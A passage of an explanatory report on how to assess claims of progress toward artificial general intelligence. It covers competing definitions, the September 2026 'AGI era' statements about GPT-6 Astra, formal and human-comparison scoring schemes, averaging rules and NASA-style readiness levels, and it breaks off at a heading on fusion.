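# Assessing Claims of Progress Toward General Machine Intelligence

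## What a claim of progress toward general intelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at about human level or above. For most of the field's history, each AI program did one thing. A chess engine, for example, could only play chess. People who work toward AGI want a machine whose abilities carry over from one kind of task to another, as a person's do. Companies and researchers now regularly make claims of progress toward that goal. A claim of progress says that a result, such as a test score, shows a system or method to be closer to AGI than what came before. Some announcements go further and declare that AGI is already here.

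Claims of progress toward AGI are hard to check, partly because people use the term to mean different things and partly because the announcements tend to be short.

### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the later history. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term independently for a book by Ben Goertzel, which was published in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor. Legg is also a co-author of the DeepMind paper, so its account of this episode is first-hand. Goertzel and Pennachin described systems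 with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to handle problems that were unknown to them at the start.

Gubrud used the human brain and the work of human minds as the standard, while Goertzel and Pennachin set no human standard and made learning part of the definition. Musser reports in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

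### Three meanings in use

One common meaning of general intelligence is matching human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and hold that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They consider only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a related definition as widely cited. It requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

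OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Franzen, 2026, in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Small changes to this wording can substantially change the standard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases it as performing all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans, which raises the share of work from most to all but lowers the required performance from outperforming humans to matching them. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition itself, arguing that wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as economically valuable, and that the definition ranks productivity above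 care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

The remaining meaning of general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. It depends mainly on how much practice or data a system needs to become good at something unfamiliar, and much less on how many things the system can already do. The ARC Prize Foundation aims to measure progress toward this kind of intelligence, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out its goal for itself. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, expects a truly intelligent machine to be more compact than a person and to have read far less.

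People who use this last meaning disagree about what counts as learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, or whether writing notes to itself is enough. Brockman considers the mechanism a detail. In his view, a system that adapts to its user's needs may keep its memories in the network or in a scratchpad.

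A system can meet one of the three meanings without meeting the others. One trained on most of what people have written might do a large share of office work but still need far more practice than a child to learn an unfamiliar game, while the child does no economically valuable work. People also confuse generality with level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, pointed out to Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He thinks many people who now say AGI really mean superintelligence.

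### Some basic vocabulary

A model is the trained network, without the software around it. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines the model's tools, memory and input. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so it is hard to say how intelligent the model is. Burnell and colleagues compare this problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the pieces fit together and people do not use the bare model.

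A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Held-out tasks are test tasks that the testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a system on them. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The description of the group matters as much as the number, because the same machine would look much worse at mathematics if the sample were professional mathematicians.

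A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer tells the best systems apart. It can still show that a system is good at the tasks.

### The five parts of a claim

A reader can break any claim of progress into five parts: the system, the tasks, the conditions, the comparison, and what the speaker infers from the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model of the same name released in September 2026, contains a fairly ordinary example. It reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

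The system here is Astra. OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from that of the ChatGPT product. It is often harder to identify which system a claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that it then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it on 10 September. Even if the proof is correct, Astra may not be able to do alone what several systems did together, as the AGI Society points out.

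OpenAI used only the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, so the 72.6% doesn't measure performance on live web tasks. The test conditions include the harness, the time allowed, the tools and the number of attempts. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, and its times per task come from simulations. The number of runs is also a condition, because a system can give very different results when it repeats the same complex task, as Burnell and colleagues warn.

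OpenAI's sentence compares Astra with its own predecessor, which scored 6.9 percentage points lower. A table further down the same post lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra. Neither comparison involves people. OpenAI infers that Astra is "the world's best computer use model", which is a small inference from scores of this kind. Inferring that Astra is closer to general intelligence would also require a definition of AGI and some reason to think that these tasks measure part of it. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability in question.

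OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson raised much the same questions about that phrase: which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims of progress differ in how much they infer from a result. The OSWorld figure is a score claim, meaning a claim that a named system got a stated result on a stated test. Anyone with access to the system and the test could in principle run it again.

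A claim to have a better method attributes a result to a technique. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reported that its Agentic Variation Operators, a design for AI agents, had scored 100% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3, which has 183 levels in 25 environments. Franzen cites the result to show how much performance can come from the software around a model. Such a result should be compared with that of the same model without the technique, because the model itself might account for the score. It also matters that the tasks were public rather than held out.

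A milestone is an intermediate result, stated in advance, that is meant to show progress toward a larger goal. Brockman made a milestone claim in the Stratechery interview when he said that, with Astra, computer use has "crossed the threshold for me". By his account, the goal dates from November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, when its founders pictured an AI that would work from screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse, and could therefore help with anything people do on a computer. The threshold is his personal judgment and has no number attached. Unlike a bare score, a milestone claim also needs a reason to think that reaching the intermediate goal brings the larger one nearer.

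The strongest claims are that AGI has already arrived, and they depend almost entirely on the definition of AGI, which some speakers provide. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had come, on the grounds that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Because the essay states this criterion, readers can judge whether to accept or reject it as a definition of AGI. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, instead set their threshold in advance. They drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and proposed to count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

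### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a couple of years to ask when AGI was created would settle on about this time, and that "I think it might be about this model". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

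Brockman hedged this claim. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," but reports that he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualifies. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* relays that exchange from a report in The New Stack. Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though the company had once expected a single moment. His statement therefore falls somewhere between claiming a milestone toward AGI and announcing its arrival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing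 term", according to Information Age.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived" in a post on X on Sunday, 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for that data centre and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. OpenAI's official account gave only benchmark results and did not describe the model as AGI.

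Set against the five parts, the two statements look like this:

| Part | Brockman, 3 September | Huang, 6 September |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, with a "might"; no harness | GPT-6 Astra; no harness |
| Tasks | Computer use as the leading example; no fixed set | None |
| Conditions | None | None for testing; only the number of chips used in training |
| Comparison | "Often at superhuman speed", with no described group of people | None |
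| Inference | The "AGI era" has begun; no definition | AGI has arrived; no definition |

OpenAI had published scores the same day, and Brockman posted separately on X that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated". Those are score claims, and several of the missing parts are in the launch post and its footnotes. In one footnote, OpenAI discloses that it ran ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness with two settings changed. But neither speaker explained which of the scores, if any, supported the conclusion about AGI. Huang's post included two figures, more than 100,000 chips for training Astra and 400,000 more to come. These measure what went into the model and what Nvidia expects to supply next, and a reader cannot infer from them what the model can do.

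The most important omission is a definition of AGI, and reporters supplied different ones. Franzen paired Brockman's remarks with the charter's wording about economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) paired them with "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that a later article from the same outlet wrongly attributed to the charter. Brockman's quoted remarks contain neither definition. Assessing the claim under the charter's wording would require results from a wide range of jobs, while the other definition would require a comparison with people across many abilities. Huang had offered a definition in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg notes that this definition does not appear in the September post.

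## Turning general intelligence into a score

To test a system against a definition of AGI, somebody has to choose the tasks, grade the system on each one and combine the grades into a verdict. Five schemes for this have shaped the debate since 2007, and Shane Legg co-authored three of them. Two of the five are mathematical formulas, and the other three compare machines with people.

### Scores from mathematics

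The oldest of the five is from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, they describe every problem as an exchange of signals. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

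The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence and wanted agents with that preference to do better on average.

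Under this formula, the IBM chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and picks that action nine times out of ten. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling the senses.

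Nobody can compute the score, because doing so requires finding the shortest program that prints a given description. That means running every shorter program to see what it prints. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones, so the search may never end. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided the problem by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, used each program as an environment, threw out those that ran too long, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected in the rest. Sampling applies the weights automatically, because a random process produces short programs more often than long ones. But the result depends on the programming language. A language in which lists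 are easy to write produces more environments built from lists, so agents that are good with lists look more intelligent. Legg and Veness warn that the choice of language can significantly affect the scores of real agents.

The weights are also open to criticism because, as *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out, they heavily favor the simplest problems. An agent that learned to do advanced science would score barely higher than one that had mastered only the short puzzles, which is odd for a measure of progress toward AGI.

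François Chollet objects to scoring performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill is a product of intelligence and a poor measure of it, because developers can buy skill with unlimited training data or build it in by hand. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

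The scope is a chosen set of tasks. For each task T, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, a sequence of training situations from which the system learns enough to solve the task, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum. The main idea is in the fraction, which divides generalization difficulty (GD) by the information available to the system. That information is the system's priors (P_T), the relevant knowledge present before training, plus its experience (E), the relevant new information received during training. GD runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the solution that cannot be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

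Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The learner is then tested on −0.1, where the right answer is "true" but the rule gives "false". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a score of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The first therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both perform equally well. A program that could play chess expertly before any training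 would score close to zero on chess, since it would have nothing left to generalize.

Priors, experience and generalization difficulty all rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so this score is also uncomputable, and Chollet suggests using approximations. For comparisons between people and machines, he recommends a simpler method, which is to take systems that can learn the same tasks and have similar prior knowledge, fix a level of skill, and see which system reaches it with the least experience. His ARC tests are an attempt to do this. The method suits large language models badly because it is very hard to tell how much of a given solution was already in their training text. The formula also ignores how much computation a system uses. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be included. Without them, a system that learned from three examples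 by running a warehouse of chips for a week would look very intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to it.

### Scores from comparison with people

Schemes that compare systems with people are easier to apply. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) place systems on a grid by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. Level 0 means no AI. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system at Level 5 outperforms everyone. Deep Blue and the Go program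 AlphaGo are Virtuoso but narrow. Language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and useless at the rest would be a Virtuoso AGI, while a system at the 85th percentile on everything would be only Competent. The framework has no fixed list of tasks that would settle such cases. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds an intermediate class between narrow and general for much the same reason. Still, the levels have given researchers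 a shared vocabulary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses the Competent level to explain what it means by AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) went further and scored general intelligence as a percentage. The paper is the source of the definition of AGI as matching a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up over a century by analysing which test scores correlate. The abilities fall into ten domains, each worth 10% of a system's AGI score.

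| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, because they retained nothing from one session to the next. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that closing this gap would take a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could close most of the others. Khoja, who had worked on the Hendrycks paper, gave a 50% chance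 that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The two totals describe models from 2023 and August 2025, so assessing a claim about a system from late 2026 requires scoring that system.

The scheme is a list of task descriptions with examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. They also call their equal weighting of the ten domains one of many reasonable choices. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% instead of 10% and the other nine domains split the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 51%.

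### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Adding up the ten domain scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that the total hides. They recommend publishing the ten scores next to the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average itself. The proposal uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, p:

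$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of domains and s_i is the score in domain i. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. It gives the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p falls toward minus infinity. Lowering p reduces how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

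Three imaginary systems with ten domains each show how much this matters:

| Scores | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 87 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The first and third systems both score 90 under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, the third still scores 90 but the first scores 0, because any product that contains a zero is zero. Anyone who says a system is "90% of the way to AGI" has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, whether strength in other abilities can make up for a missing one.

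The same thing happens with real scores. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 57, but its geometric mean was 0, only because it scored 0 in long-term memory storage. Had it scored 30 in that domain, its arithmetic mean would have risen by three points to 60, and its geometric mean would have risen to 54. But GPT-4's geometric mean was also 0, so by that measure the two models were equally far from AGI, even though GPT-5 could do things that GPT-4 could not.

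Fourati's answer is to avoid choosing a single exponent. The coherence-based measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

The score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati supports these numbers by noting that they are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, including one on which GPT-4 got about 6%. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason for percentages on different tests to match.

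The measure also depends on the number that replaces scores of zero. Zeros cause trouble in the formula when p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces them with one millionth. This is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 and not 0. With the same replacement, the imaginary system with nine perfect scores and one zero would have a geometric mean of 25, if its scores are written as fractions of 1.

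A bigger difficulty is that strict averages depend on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as two domains, on which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40 out of 100. If they had combined these into one memory domain with a score of 20, GPT-5's geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would have been 54, with no change in the model. The same problem occurs within domains. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five narrower abilities, including adaptation, on which it scored zero. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would reduce that 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights.

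Whether a strict or a lenient rule is right depends on a factual question, how far one ability can stand in for another. Fourati thinks the weakest part limits the whole, as in many engineered systems. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree and compare intelligence to an engine with some defective parts. They say developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model very long inputs, which works for a while but fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the arithmetic mean is too generous for long jobs and perhaps about fair for short ones.

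### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework mostly avoids the averaging problem by not producing a total score. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Developers should not see the tasks beforehand, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms.

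The result is a profile of ten percentiles. The DeepMind researchers consider a score below the median on even one faculty a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no sample contains the full range of human ability.

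Requiring a system to beat the median on all ten faculties is stricter than it sounds. Half of the people in the sample are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but a large majority of people would still fail a test that one might casually call "average human level".

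Some averaging remains, because getting one percentile for memory, say, means combining scores from many memory tasks. The DeepMind researchers leave open whether to use a simple average or a statistical model of how hard each task is. Percentiles also can't distinguish a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample from one that does so by a wide margin. The largest gap is the lack of suitable tests. The researchers say that good benchmarks are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good ones for other abilities are public, so developers may have trained on them. The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems.

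### Do AI test scores share one general factor?

Psychologists sum up human intelligence in one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, g, explains it. In a typical set of human tests, one factor accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people. If AI systems showed the same pattern, a single score would lose less information, and disputes over averaging rules would matter less.

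Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor by treating models as test-takers. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing because developers did not report every model on every test. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers.

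The first component explained 90% of the variation among those 19 models, far more than g does among people. Part of that figure arises because later models generally do better than earlier ones on every test, which makes any two tests look related. When Krakauer subtracted this steady improvement, the share fell to 77%, and a check against randomly shuffled data confirmed that the factor was still there. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, found a general factor that explained about 66%. They preferred to call it achievement, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve new problems.

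The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories starting to specialise instead of all following the same recipe of larger models and more data. For the period after September 2024, the share was 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but that group contains only four models, too few for any test of significance. A second factor, which might separate step-by-step reasoning from recall, did not pass the statistical check in any group large enough to test. Saturation could also account for some of the drop, since scores crowded near the maximum correlate less.

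After Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialization hidden under the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so after its removal each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation negative whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, and they include competition mathematics with PhD-level science and school arithmetic with programming.

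Krakauer concludes that AI is developing away from general intelligence in the psychologists' sense and toward a growing collection of specialised abilities. This conclusion depends on treating a dominant single factor as the sign of AGI. But the size of that factor measures how closely scores rise and fall together across models, not how high they are. If every model scored between 95 and 100 on every test, the general factor could still be very weak.

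A strong general factor also does not justify using the arithmetic mean. The five benchmarks that produced the 90% figure all test knowledge, mathematics, science or code. None tests long-term memory or hearing, so those abilities could not have weakened the correlation.

### The objection to using tests built for people

Before psychologists compare two groups on a test, they check that it measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. Critics of human-based scoring doubt that this property holds between people and machines. Researchers can infer a lot about a person from a short memory test because they have seen how thousands of other people's results on it relate to the rest of their abilities. A machine may get the same result by a different method, and then the result may imply much less, or something else.

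Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models at the time did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns. When testers described the same patterns in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models' low scores on the visual version mainly reflected weak vision, rather than the weak reasoning a psychologist would normally infer. Khoja and Hiscott also report that when an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, the models' performance dropped sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

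Machines' use of tools raises a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues imagine a system that can search the internet taking a test of memory for historical events. The test would measure its ability to search. People read text by sight or touch, whereas a language model receives it directly, so no human ability corresponds exactly to the way a model takes in text. Some machine abilities, such as sensing distance by laser, would not appear in a list of human faculties.

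Krakauer adds a statistical version of the objection. Psychologists draw their test-takers from a natural population, whereas AI models come in a sequence, each built to improve on the last, and share much of their training data. Their developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise scores on them. Any of these factors can make scores on different tests correlate without a common ability behind them. Test scores may also cluster differently in AI models than in people. In Krakauer's data, school arithmetic and competition mathematics fell into different clusters, although Hendrycks and colleagues would count both as mathematical ability. This evidence is only tentative because the data cover just 19 models.

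Hendrycks and colleagues defend human-based tests on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test for human-level AI has to start from what humans can do. They break intelligence into many narrow abilities partly to catch systems that use a strength to cover a weakness, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the originals. Burnell and colleagues accept that a machine may work differently from a person, but they would test each faculty with tasks in several formats so that a quirk of one format does not decide the result. On this view, the Raven's example supports careful testing, because a second version of the same task exposed the weakness.

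Chollet proposes designing tests to be fair to both people and machines. Such a test would state all the prior knowledge it assumes, limit this to what people have, and allow no more practice than a person could get. This deals with the advantage machines get from enormous training data, but it leaves open whether the same score means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

Accepting that machines may work differently also does not fully answer the objection. A system that passes every item on a planning test can do those items, whatever its method. Concluding that it can plan requires evidence about machines, which a century of research on people cannot supply. Chollet would get that evidence by measuring how well benchmark success predicts success at a range of real tasks. Burnell and colleagues agree that this work is still necessary for their ten faculties. They expect a system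 that cannot plan to do badly on long, multi-step jobs, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate this link.

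## Milestones and gate reviews in large engineering programmes

Scoring schemes grade existing systems, but the managers of a space mission or a fusion laboratory have to decide whether to keep funding a machine that hasn't been built, often years before anyone can test it. They rely mostly on readiness levels, which grade a technology by the evidence that it works, and on gate reviews, which tie the next round of funding to criteria fixed in advance. Researchers have adapted both to AI.

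### NASA's readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s, first with seven levels and later with nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. The table below condenses the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008), which reprints a draft NASA table pairing each level with the evidence a team needs to complete it.

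| Level | What the team has | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | A written case for its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A rough working version, tested in the laboratory | Test performance that agrees with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
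| 5 | A better version, tested in a simulated operating environment | Agreement with predictions; a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype, tested under critical conditions | Agreement with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype working in the real environment, such as space | Agreement with predictions |
| 8 | The final product, qualified by test and analysis | Test performance that verifies predictions |
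| 9 | The final product, used in a real mission | Documented results of the mission |

Levels 3 to 8 require much the same kind of evidence. The team predicts how the device will perform, tests it and shows that the result matches the prediction. At higher levels, the device is more complete and the test is closer to real use. An impressive demonstration that nobody predicted doesn't meet this standard, because it suggests that the team doesn't yet understand its own device.

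Neighbouring levels are easy to confuse. In the 2008 draft, the short definition of level 6 mentions an "operation environment" and the short definition of level 7 an "operational environment", and only the longer descriptions separate them. In 2014, NASA studied how its staff assigned levels, which produced numerous findings and clarifications. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* notes that some organisations have tailored the definitions to their own products, so a "level 6" from one agency may not match a "level 6" from another. Software fits the scale less well than hardware. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a page about the agency's Earth science technology, acknowledges that information systems need more precise categories.

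A readiness level applies only to a particular use. Engineers lower it when they move a proven part into a new design or a harsher environment. By the usual rule, a system gets the level of its least mature essential part, so a spacecraft with eight essential parts at level 9 and one at level 3 is at level 3.

### Gate reviews

At a gate review, the funder compares a project's results with criteria that everyone knew before the work began. The funder then pays for the next stage, asks for more work on the current one, or ends the project. Each stage usually costs more than the last, so it is cheapest to drop a weak idea early. Setting the criteria first matters because, after several years and a lot of money, almost everyone involved has a reason to find the results good enough.

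Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't guarantee that they capture the goal, or that they leave nothing important open.

### Fusion and the choice of boundary

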